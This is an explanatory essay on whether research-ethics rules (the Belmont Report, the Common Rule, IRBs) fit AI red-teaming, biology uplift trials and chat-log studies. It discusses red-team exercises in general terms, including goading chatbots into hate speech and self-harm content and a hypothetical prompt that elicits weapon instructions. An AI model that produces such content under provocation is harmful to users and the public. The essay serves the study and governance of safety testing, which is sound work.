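# Research-ethics review of AI red-teaming and audits: do the Belmont principles and institutional review boards fit?

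## What the Belmont principles and the Common Rule require

Red-teamers try to make an AI system behave harmfully so that its developers can fix the faults they find. Auditors, who often come from outside the company, check a system against a standard such as fairness, safety or legality. Both kinds of evaluation raise questions of research ethics because they can put people at risk. A tester may spend hours reading abusive text, and the data behind a test may include private details of people who never learn of the test.

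The United States has had a system for protecting people in research since the 1970s. Its principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, and a federal regulation, the Common Rule, turns them into duties. Institutional review boards (IRBs), which most other countries call research ethics committees, must approve the research the rule covers before it begins. The system's designers had medical and behavioural experiments in mind, and whether it applies to a particular AI evaluation depends mostly on a few definitions.

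### The Belmont Report

Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in 1974 to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. Two years earlier, the press had exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men in Alabama for forty years to observe untreated syphilis and withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure. The commission published the Belmont Report in 1978, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and named it after the conference centre where it had met. The report is more often dated 1979, when it was printed in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

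The *Belmont Report* pairs each of its three principles with a practice. Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, and giving extra protection to those who are less able to. It is practiced through informed consent, in which researchers explain what the study involves, make sure the person understands it, and leave the choice free of pressure. Beneficence means avoiding harm and, where some risk is unavoidable, getting the most benefit for the least risk. It requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it, and it governs the selection of subjects. Researchers should not pick people because they are poor or easy to reach when the findings will mainly help others. The commission's example was the Tuskegee study, in which rural Black men bore the whole burden of research on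 a disease that also affected other people.

The commission also had to separate research from ordinary medical care, since doctors try things on patients every day without running a study. It distinguished the two by purpose, since care aims to help a particular patient and research aims to produce knowledge that applies beyond that patient. Where the two mix, *The Belmont Report* states that an activity should go through review if it contains "any element of research." The line between research and routine product testing is similarly blurred in the AI industry, but the commission had no reason to consider that case.

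The Belmont Report states principles and is not legally binding by itself. HHS used it to revise its regulations in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The government issued the core of those regulations as a policy for many agencies in 1991, hence the name "Common Rule", then amended it in 2005 and revised it heavily in January 2017, as HHS's *Excerpts from the January 19, 2017 Revised Common Rule Preamble* records. The 2017 revision is still the law. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition of the regulation, gives the text as of 4 June 2026, and the latest amendment it lists is from June 2018.

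What the Common Rule requires of a project depends on the answers to a series of questions. If the answer to any of the first three is no, the inquiry ends.

### Does the rule cover the institution?

The Common Rule applies to research on people that is "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency that has adopted it. An institution that does such research with federal support must assure the government in writing that it will comply, and must certify that an IRB has approved each non-exempt study. Kaushik, Lipton and London give a simpler summary in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, where they write that the regulations bind only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow them.

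Most private AI laboratories pay for their own testing, so the Common Rule does not cover it. A company may still choose to follow the rule, and can hire an independent IRB to review its studies. Legally, coverage depends on the support for each study, so a company that takes a federal grant for a study of human subjects must follow the rule for that study. A privately funded university project may fall outside the rule, although many universities have a policy of sending all their research on people through the same board.

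The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for clinical studies of the products it regulates, including medical devices, so a company that tests a diagnostic AI on patients may need IRB review even without federal funding. The head of a federal agency can also require some or all of the Common Rule's protections for work that the agency supports but the rule would not otherwise cover. An agency that funds red-teaming could therefore require IRB review without a change in the regulation.

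### Is the activity research?

The eCFR text of the Common Rule defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation ...". The final condition excludes a good deal of AI testing. For example, a team that attacks chatbots to learn which methods work on them in general is doing research, but a developer who runs the same attacks before a release to find and patch flaws in one product is not.

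Much red-teaming in industry has both aims. The commission's rule that an activity with "any element" of research should be reviewed would cover these mixed cases. The Common Rule has much the same effect, because an activity that meets its definition of research counts as research even if it is part of a programme called something else, such as "quality assurance". For a private company the label hardly matters, because whether the Common Rule covers its work at all has already been settled.

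The regulation also lists four activities that do not count as research. One is authorised operational activity in support of intelligence, defence or other national security missions, which could cover much of the government's own testing of AI models. Another is journalism and scholarship, but only where the work focuses "directly on the specific individuals" whose information the writer collects. This exclusion covers a profile of an executive but does not obviously cover a newspaper's statistical audit of a hiring algorithm. The newspaper would rarely need it, though, because it is unlikely to have federal funding. The other two activities are public health surveillance and the collection of information by criminal justice agencies for their own investigations.

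### Is there a human subject?

A human subject is "a living individual about whom" an investigator either (i) "obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses, studies or analyses them, or (ii) "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". The second limb covers people whom researchers may never meet.

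Interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject. Intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. On a natural reading, a researcher who secretly changes what a person sees on a website has intervened, even if the two never communicate.

Limb (ii) requires information to be both private and identifiable. Information is private if it concerns behaviour that the person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. The regulation's example is a medical record. A public post is usually not private, even under a real name. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows or can readily find out whose it is, so a medical record stripped of names and other clues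 no longer qualifies. Because what an investigator can "readily" find out changes with the available tools, the regulation requires the agencies to reconsider the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with the help of experts in re-identification.

For AI evaluation, the most important words in the definition are probably "about whom". Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information about a person from information that merely comes from a person. Their main example is a worker whom researchers hire online to label training data. The researchers interact with the worker and use the labels, but the labels describe pictures or sentences, and the researchers could have written them themselves. On a strict reading, the worker is therefore not a subject. The same distinction determines whether people paid to attack a chatbot are subjects.

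IRBs disagree on how strictly to read the definition of human-subjects research. According to Whittier College's guidance, which Kaushik and colleagues quote, interviews about "things, products, or policies", such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not qualify. Under Loyola University's guidance, a project qualifies if the researchers plan to publish the data and gather them through any direct or indirect interaction with participants, whoever or whatever the data are about. Under the Whittier approach, a study of an algorithm is a study of a thing. The researcher fills in a form, the board replies that the project does not involve human subjects, and the review ends. The same study could need review under the Loyola approach if people took part in it.

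Researchers seem to seldom bring such questions to a board, or at least seldom report doing so. Kaushik and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Shmueli and others counted 703 language-processing papers that used crowdworkers and appeared at leading venues between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of them, about 2 percent, described IRB review or an exemption. This figure doesn't show how often researchers broke a rule, because some of the other papers may well have involved no human subjects on the strict reading.

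Limb (i) also has a gap, because it assumes that the same investigator gathers the information and uses it. In machine learning, one team often collects a large dataset and releases it for others to analyse. Kaushik and colleagues describe datasets released with anonymous codes for the workers who wrote the entries. Geva and others later used such datasets to train models that predict which worker wrote a given text. The first team may have needed no review because it did not study the workers, and the second may have needed none because it never interacted with them and worked from anonymous data. If one team had done both, it would have needed IRB review.

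The Common Rule classifies data by source and treats data that are already public as low-risk. In *Where Are Human Subjects in Big Data Research?* (2016), Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford argued that in data science the harm often comes from what researchers do with the data afterwards. One of their examples was a study that applied geographic profiling to public information to unmask the pseudonymous artist Banksy. They also objected that the proposed revision of the rule would leave most uses of public datasets outside the regulation, and the final 2017 version did.

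### Is the work exempt?

Research on people can still escape most of the Common Rule's requirements if it falls into one of eight listed categories. Three of them matter most for AI evaluation:

- Surveys, interviews, educational tests and the observation of public behaviour are exempt if the researchers record the answers without identities, or if disclosure could not reasonably expose the participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Researchers who want to keep identifiable and sensitive answers can still have the exemption, but only after a limited IRB review of their privacy arrangements.
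- "Benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance are exempt under similar conditions on the data. The intervention must be brief and harmless, and the investigator must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is one of the regulation's examples. If the researchers deceive participants about the study, the exemption applies only where participants have agreed beforehand to being misled.
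- Secondary research, meaning the reuse of information that someone collected for another purpose, is exempt if the information is publicly available. It is also exempt if the researchers record it without identities, do not contact the people concerned and do not try to re-identify them.

Kaushik and colleagues write that only an IRB can decide that a project is exempt, and cite section 46.109(a). That section gives the IRB authority over exempt research only where limited review is a condition of the exemption, and does not specify who decides in the remaining cases. Universities commonly forbid researchers to exempt their own projects, so the practical advice is sound, but it rests on institutional policy more than on the section they cite.

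This part of the regulation may soon change. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS says that it "is considering revising" the Common Rule to widen exemptions "for certain low-risk research activities", clarify terminology and make trivial changes to a study plan easier to handle. PRIM&R, an American association for research-oversight professionals, dates the agenda entry to 1 July 2026 in its policy tracker, *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, and lists it as an upcoming proposed rule. Avi Blizovsky (2026) pointed out in October, in the Hebrew-language article *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, that the entry does not contain the wording of the new exemptions. According to the same article, HHS concedes in the entry that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. None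 of the changes HHS has named would extend the rule to private laboratories.

### What an IRB must find before it approves a study

A study that is covered and not exempt goes to an IRB, which has at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are non-scientific and at least one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. If the study is on a published list of eligible types and involves no more than minimal risk, a single experienced reviewer can approve it, but only the full board can reject it. Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily meet "in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological tests.

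The criteria for approval in section 46.111 clearly reflect the Belmont principles. Researchers must minimise the risks to subjects, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the research is expected to produce. They must select subjects equitably. They must also seek informed consent and document it, unless the board waives either step. Where appropriate, the research plan must provide for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe, and for protecting privacy and confidentiality. Subjects who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners and economically disadvantaged people, need additional safeguards.

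Some research becomes impossible if everyone in it must first agree. Section 46.116(f) therefore allows an IRB to waive consent, or to alter what participants learn beforehand, provided that it finds and documents all of the following:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it with information in a non-identifiable form.
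4. The waiver or alteration will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information after taking part.

Inconvenience is not a ground for waiving consent. A researcher who could ask for consent but expects many refusals has a weak case under the second condition. The first condition rules out a waiver for research that poses more than minimal risk, however important the finding.

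The criterion on risks and benefits includes an instruction that has become important for AI. Under the eCFR text, an IRB should not count the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings among the research risks for which it is responsible. The text's only example is "the possible effects of the research on public policy", which suggests that the instruction is meant to keep a board from blocking a study of welfare or policing because its members dislike the policies it might lead to.

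Under the Common Rule, a review board counts the importance of the knowledge a study may produce as a benefit, but does not count the damage others might later do with that knowledge as a risk. If a red team plans to publish a prompt that reliably makes chatbots explain how to build a weapon, the board can ask whether writing the prompt will distress the testers. It should not consider what strangers will do with the prompt after publication, which is surely the larger worry. Stanford University set up a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, to consider such effects.

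The approval criteria concern risks "to subjects", so they offer little protection to people outside the study, even when the harm is immediate. The reporting requirement is slightly broader, since institutions must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve "risks to subjects or others". A board can therefore learn of harm to a bystander after it has happened, though it had no clear duty to weigh that risk beforehand.

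### Where data minimisation comes from

Data minimisation is the duty to collect and keep only the personal data that the stated purpose needs. It comes from data-protection law, though evaluators of AI often speak of it as a principle of research ethics. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, and a neighbouring clause limits how long an organisation may keep the data in identifiable form. Where the GDPR applies, it covers both companies and universities, regardless of who funds the work or whether it is research.

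The Common Rule only partly matches the GDPR's limit on collecting unneeded data. Its privacy criterion calls for "adequate provisions to protect the privacy of subjects" and to keep the data confidential, where appropriate. This mainly requires researchers to look after the data they hold. A team that collected far more than it needed, then encrypted it and restricted access, could argue that it had met the criterion, although it would already have breached the GDPR by collecting the surplus. Two other provisions come closer. Several exemptions depend on recording information without identities, which gives researchers a good reason to leave names out. The third condition for a waiver of consent does test necessity, but it applies only to researchers who ask for a waiver.

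### An invented red-team exercise

Suppose a university team is studying how chatbots fail with a grant from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that has adopted the Common Rule. The team recruits forty adult students, who each spend two hours trying to get a commercial chatbot to produce racist insults and encouragement of self-harm. The team saves the conversations, records each student's age, and gives the students a mood questionnaire before and after to learn how the work affects them.

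The grant brings the project under the rule. The project is research because the team wants findings about chatbots and testers in general. The students are human subjects under limb (i) because the team interacts with them and analyses information about their moods. The exemption for surveys does not apply, since it covers only research limited to surveys and similar methods, and the students also attack a chatbot. The exemption for benign interventions does not apply either, because the team has every reason to expect offensive material. The project therefore needs IRB review.

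The board would probably spend most of its time on whether two hours of racist abuse and talk of self-harm is more than people ordinarily meet in daily life. Many people come across such text online, but few set out to produce it for two hours, so reasonable reviewers could differ. The board might ask the team to screen out students at particular risk, allow breaks, and let anyone stop without losing payment. It would check whether the consent form describes the material plainly and whether the team is recruiting students whose grades it controls. It would want names stored separately from the conversations. It would have no reason to waive consent, because the team can ask the students for it. The board should not weigh whether the successful attacks are safe to publish.

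Small changes to the project can change whether the Common Rule requires review. If the chatbot's developer runs the same exercise with its own staff and money, the Rule does not apply, even though the staff read the same insults. If the university team drops the questionnaire and the ages and analyses only the chatbot's replies, a board that reads "about whom" strictly may decide that there are no human subjects. The students would then lose the protection of review because the team had recorded less about them, though their exposure had not changed. If a program writes the attacks and no person takes part, no one falls under limb (i).

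Limb (ii) could still apply. Suppose that during the automated version the chatbot prints a real woman's home address and medical history, and the team saves the reply for analysis. She has never dealt with the researchers, but they now hold identifiable private information about her, so she may have become a human subject. When a project that was not planned to involve human subjects is going to involve them, the regulation requires IRB approval first, unless an exemption applies. The team would also need either her consent or a waiver. The third waiver condition would be hard to meet, because the team could delete her name and address and still count the leak and describe its type, which is all it needs to show that the chatbot leaks medical histories.

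## Volunteers and chat logs: two studies of people using AI models

The Common Rule fits an AI evaluation best when the evaluators recruit volunteers and study how they interact with a model. The volunteers are clearly human subjects, the researchers can ask for their consent, and many of the risks fall on people inside the study. Even so, AI researchers often don't mention ethical review or consent in their papers. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to search papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected original data from people, about 26 percent reported independent ethical review and about 18 percent reported consent. Some of the other teams may have obtained both without reporting it.

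Two evaluations run in 2024 and 2025 reported much more. One was a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The other, a project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on emotional reliance on ChatGPT, combined a trial with consenting participants and an analysis of chats by ordinary customers, who had not signed up for a study.

### A laboratory trial with novices

AI developers worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models score well on written biology tests, but these don't show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help. In an uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers a model, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do.

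Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 volunteers were adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and four in five were undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

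The volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions for reaching them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed them, so the trial found no significant benefit from the models. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the team later pooled all the tasks, it estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 means that AI lowered the success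 rate.

The headline result is less reassuring than it seems. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent in the two groups. So few people finished in either group that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

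### What the board could review

The Common Rule probably did not require review of this trial, because the grants that Hong and colleagues acknowledge came from private sources, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The team still sent its protocol and all amendments to Advarra, a commercial IRB, which approved them. The volunteers gave written consent, and the team told them in the consent materials that they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent.

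The team also took precautions against physical harm. Volunteers completed biosafety training before they started. The bacteria and the viral carrier they handled do not cause disease, and the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens. The team kept the tasks biologically separate, so that together they did not form one working procedure.

Boards have long experience of judging precautions like these, but it is harder to judge how they fit with the study's design. The team withheld technical instruction to imitate a novice working without help, which left beginners in a real laboratory to follow whatever instructions they got from a website or chatbot. A board could ask whether the safety training made up for this and when staff would step in. It could also ask about the bonus for completing the protocol, since a bonus gives a worried volunteer a reason to stay. The tracking software,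 which recorded how volunteers used their computers, is another possible concern. Hong and colleagues report Advarra's approval but do not describe what Advarra discussed.

The board's review does not cover the danger that prompted the trial. A paper showing where a chatbot helps and where it fails could be useful to someone planning an attack, but under the instruction on long-range effects, an IRB should not consider that risk. The volunteers also gained laboratory skills. If one of them misused those skills, the victims would be outside the study, and the approval criteria cover only risks to subjects.

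Active Site had a separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security consider the question of misuse. The board advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, had one seat each. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but the Forum did have a seat on the board that decided whether to publish a result about its members' products. The Common Rule bars IRB members from reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, and the same standard would have been sensible here. Because the result was reassuring, the conflict matters less than it would have if the trial had found a large effect.

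Moving such a study onto computers removes most of what an IRB would examine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave written biology questions to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and longer coding tasks to 47 people with scientific backgrounds. Nobody handled cells, so participants faced no physical risk, but the findings could still interest an attacker. Under the Common Rule, the depth of review depends on the risk to volunteers, which can be low even when the risk to the public is high.

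### The consented trial of ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two papers on people who use ChatGPT for company or emotional support. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in full. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises that trial and adds an analysis of how OpenAI's customers used ChatGPT.

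The trial enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups. Regular questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. The analysis covered the 981 people who completed the study.

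On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year or something else could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures. At equal levels of use, the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though this advantage faded among heavy users. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot but not the time people spent with it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use it more.

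OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval from WCG, another commercial IRB. According to Fang and colleagues, participants gave explicit informed consent, including to the use of their conversations. OpenAI removed any personal details from the text and audio before passing the data to MIT. The consent form and every survey directed people to mental-health resources, and the team watched for extreme daily use but saw none. These were reasonable precautions for a study in which the chatbot might cause the harm being measured.

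A board might have asked more about what happened to the people who did not finish. Participants received $100 for completing the full study, a stronger incentive to stay than Active Site's hourly pay. Even so, fewer than four in ten of those who enrolled were included in the analysis, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who missed too many surveys or barely used the chatbot. If some people left because they felt worse, the results would understate the harm, and those people would have missed the offers of help that came with later surveys.

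### The analysis of ChatGPT logs

A trial that assigns voices and topics can't show how people behave when they choose for themselves, so OpenAI's staff also studied real use of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface. They compared a random sample of its users with a group of "power users". Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by messages sent on any one day joined the second group and stayed in it for the rest of the study.

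The staff then ran classifiers on transcripts of the conversations. Each classifier is a language model that answers a question, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name. Five classifiers checked for broad themes, including loneliness and dependence. Twenty narrower ones ran only if a broad one had detected a related theme.

Published figures for the size of this analysis differ. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which readers could easily take to mean conversations. Phang and colleagues count just over 3 million conversations and about 36 million classifications, so the 40 million figure most likely refers to classifier results.

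The analysis found that emotional conversations were rare and that a small group of users accounted for a large share of them. Among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most almost never triggered a given classifier. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI also offered both groups a short pop-up survey, which 4,076 people answered. Respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations.

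According to Phang and colleagues, no person read the conversations. The classifiers returned only labels, and the study stored none of the text. OpenAI adds that it excluded users who had reported being under 18. The labels and survey answers remained linked to each user's internal identifier, so the researchers could follow individuals for about three months. Phang and colleagues report IRB approval only for the trial. For the logs, they state that the work complied with OpenAI's own policy on user data.

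### How the log analysis fares under the Common Rule

The Common Rule probably did not apply to OpenAI's log analysis, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing in the papers suggests federal support for the work. If a federally funded university team had done the same work with the same access, it would first have had to ask whether the users were human subjects under limb (ii), the part of the definition about identifiable private information.

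The study was about the chatbot's users, because it measured their loneliness and dependence. Their chats were also private, because people who confide in a chatbot give it information for their own purposes and can reasonably expect it not to become public.

It is less clear whether the information was identifiable. The researchers worked with internal identifiers and did not need names, but OpenAI runs the accounts, so someone at the company could presumably look up whose they are. Phang and colleagues write that they did not use the identifiers to bring in other data about users, but identifiability under the regulation depends on what an investigator could readily find out. A barrier between the research team and the account records would have made the case for non-identifiability much stronger, but the paper does not describe one.

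A study that discards the text may still fall under limb (ii), which also covers private information that researchers generate. A label showing that a particular user seems emotionally dependent on a chatbot is new information about that person, and may well be more sensitive than most of what they typed.

The exemption for secondary research would be hard to claim. Because the chats were not public, the team would have to record its data in a form that did not reveal identities and avoid contacting the people concerned. Labels tied to a traceable identifier arguably fail the first condition, and the pop-up survey fails the second for everyone who received it. The exemption would be much easier to claim for a count of emotional conversations with no link to individual users. OpenAI did something close to this in a preliminary analysis of 398,707 anonymised conversations.

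A board would therefore probably have had to review the main analysis, and the team would have asked it to waive consent. The board might well accept that the risk was minimal, since nobody read the chats. It would be harder to convince that asking for consent was impracticable, because OpenAI had already shown users a pop-up and could have used another to ask permission. The best reply is that people who agree would differ from people who refuse, and that the few heavy users who matter most might be the most likely to refuse. Phang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their survey. That reply has some force, but the regulation allows a waiver only if the research would be impracticable without one, and an imperfect sample does not make it impracticable. A sensible compromise would have been to tell users about the study, let them opt out, and replace the account identifier with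 a random code that nobody could trace back.

The analysis does better on data minimisation. The team kept labels but no text, and it ran the narrower classifiers only where they were relevant. This was meant to save computing, but it also reduced the amount of sensitive data created. The team needed identifiers to follow people over time, but not to compare the average power user with the average member of the random sample. It is harder to say whether the team needed to follow every power user for months or could have learned as much from a smaller group.

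### Does it matter that nobody reads the chats?

One argument for automated classification is that it avoids what people are likely to fear most, a stranger reading their conversations. If a program reads them and keeps only labels, no employee learns what anyone confided, and the study creates no new store of text that could leak. The method also makes it possible to find rare problems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, so a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about three.

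Other log studies give the same assurance. According to a Harvard summary, the working paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, which covered about 1.1 million conversations, states that "No member of the research team ever saw the content of user messages."

The objection is that consent does more than protect privacy. Under the Belmont principle of respect for persons, it also lets people decide whether to take part in research. A man who talks to a chatbot late at night because he is lonely may not want the company to score his loneliness, even if only a program does the scoring. If he doesn't know about the study, he can't refuse to take part or correct a wrong label. A company could also use the labels commercially, to learn which customers are most attached to its product, though there is no sign that OpenAI did.

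Phang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They believe that users should be told about, and opt in to, "any experiments relating to emotional well-being". They do not extend this to the observation of logs. There is a good reason to treat the two differently, since only experiments change what happens to people. But the Common Rule protects people in both, and limb (ii) exists largely for people whom researchers never approach.

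Few people would regard accepting terms of service as agreement to a particular study, although companies can point to that acceptance, and some researchers concede this. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) analysed a sales platform's conversations under its existing user agreement, without IRB review. The customers included elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure. The paper suggests that the secondary-research exemption might apply, but acknowledges that blanket acceptance of terms "does not constitute informed consent for research publication".

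Automated classification answers the worry about confidentiality well but does little to answer the objection about consent. OpenAI's log analysis can still be defended on the grounds that the risk was low, the question was important, and asking permission would have distorted the sample. Teams give reasons like these when they ask for a waiver of consent, and under the Common Rule an IRB decides whether they are good enough.

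### WildChat and other shared conversations

Researchers can ask users for consent first and still collect a very large number of chats. *WildChat* (2024) describes a dataset whose creators offered free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in return for the conversations. Users saw an agreement about how their data would be collected, used and shared, and did not need an account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that they had to consent twice. The project gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The creators published them after removing the personal details they found and replacing each user's IP address with a code.

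WildChat's users had a choice that OpenAI's customers did not, but they gave up far more confidentiality, because anyone can read what they wrote. Researchers soon found that some personal information had not been removed. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined the personal disclosures in the dataset and warned that WildChat's collection method might attract sensitive or forbidden requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that researchers who found remaining personal information told the dataset's creators, who then removed more of it. The users had agreed to publication, but many probably did not expect their identifying details to be published.

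As researchers find new uses for the conversations, it also becomes less clear whether users' consent covers them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 of the conversations as evaluation data to find cases where the AI failed its user. This is close to what a user might expect, and on a strict reading of "about whom" the study concerns the chatbot. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, linked conversations from different internet addresses when the researchers suspected that the same person had written them. A user willing to publish separate chats might not have agreed to a combined record of them.

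The same researchers used the latest version of WildChat, which leaves out some users who had asked for removal. Anyone who uses their data must fetch the conversations from the official dataset, so later removals should carry over to new users of the data, though they can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Researchers who reuse public chats seldom need a full review. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots for advice, used public, de-identified data, so its researchers decided themselves that it did not need IRB review. They were probably right, although many universities would want the board to decide. In practice, the users' main protection is whatever safeguards whoever first collected the chats arranged.

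The same advice study also drew on *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that people had made accessible through the "share" button on chatbot platforms. An IRB approved the collection, and its creators removed personal details and prohibited attempts to identify anyone. But a person who shares a link to show a friend an answer has not agreed to join a research dataset. The explicit agreement of WildChat's users is a much better basis for research, even though the exemption for public information covers both datasets equally.

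WildChat may conflict with the Belmont principle of justice. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that its users may have had lower incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to test the model's limits with explicit material. The users are anonymous, so nobody knows whether these guesses are right. If the first two are, people with few alternatives gave up their privacy to use a chatbot, while the research mostly benefits others.

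The unusual mix of users also limits what the data can show. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyzed logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, which the researchers could not release, and repeated the analysis on a later version of WildChat. The WildChat data had huge, irregular spikes of activity, and the researchers used only conversations from before September 2024. This supports OpenAI's argument that people who opt in are a poor guide to everyone else.

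Several newer studies combine consent with restricted access. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid people who chose to contribute their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, and only authorised researchers could see the de-identified text. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used chats from people whose experiences were often traumatic and in some cases deadly. The researchers obtained IRB approval, de-identified the logs and decided not to release them in full. Outside researchers therefore can't check all the evidence, but that limit seems reasonable for such sensitive material.

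*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) is an IRB-approved study of what AI can infer about people from their chats. Donors knew the purpose before they handed over their ChatGPT histories, and the researchers analysed only versions without identifying details. The researchers also collected information about caste from Indian participants, but held it back for a separate study with stronger safeguards. Holding it back was careful, but under the principle of data minimisation, researchers should ask whether they need information before they collect it.

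Even a well-run donation scheme obtains consent only from the person who donates. Chat histories can also describe a partner's illness or a colleague's misconduct, and those people have not consented. They may be human subjects too if researchers study what the chats reveal about them and can readily identify them.

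## People paid to make a chatbot say harmful things

Researchers ran the trials of laboratory novices and ChatGPT users to learn about the people who took part. In red-teaming, the developer usually wants to learn about the chatbot, and pays people who are good at finding its weak points to provoke it. These testers read abusive material for hours and often write it too, so they may need protection as much as any volunteer in a psychology experiment, but it is less clear that research ethics should provide it. A red-teamer could be a research subject, a worker whom employment law ought to protect, or both.

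### Two early studies

Facebook's AI researchers ran one of the first large studies of this kind, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021). They hired crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through a website. Each worker chatted with a bot for 14 turns, tried to goad it into an unsafe reply, and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels.

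The team collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages and used them to train safety filters and safer chatbots. About 40 percent of the messages were offensive. Workers wrote two-thirds of these, or roughly 20,000 messages, many of them hate speech or personal attacks. The paper's main text does not give the number of workers, so it does not show how much of this any one person wrote. Its ethics section discusses how safe a chatbot must be before release, cultural differences in what people find offensive, and the risks of publishing unsafe models. It does not discuss the workers' consent or wellbeing, though Facebook may have had safeguards that the section leaves out.

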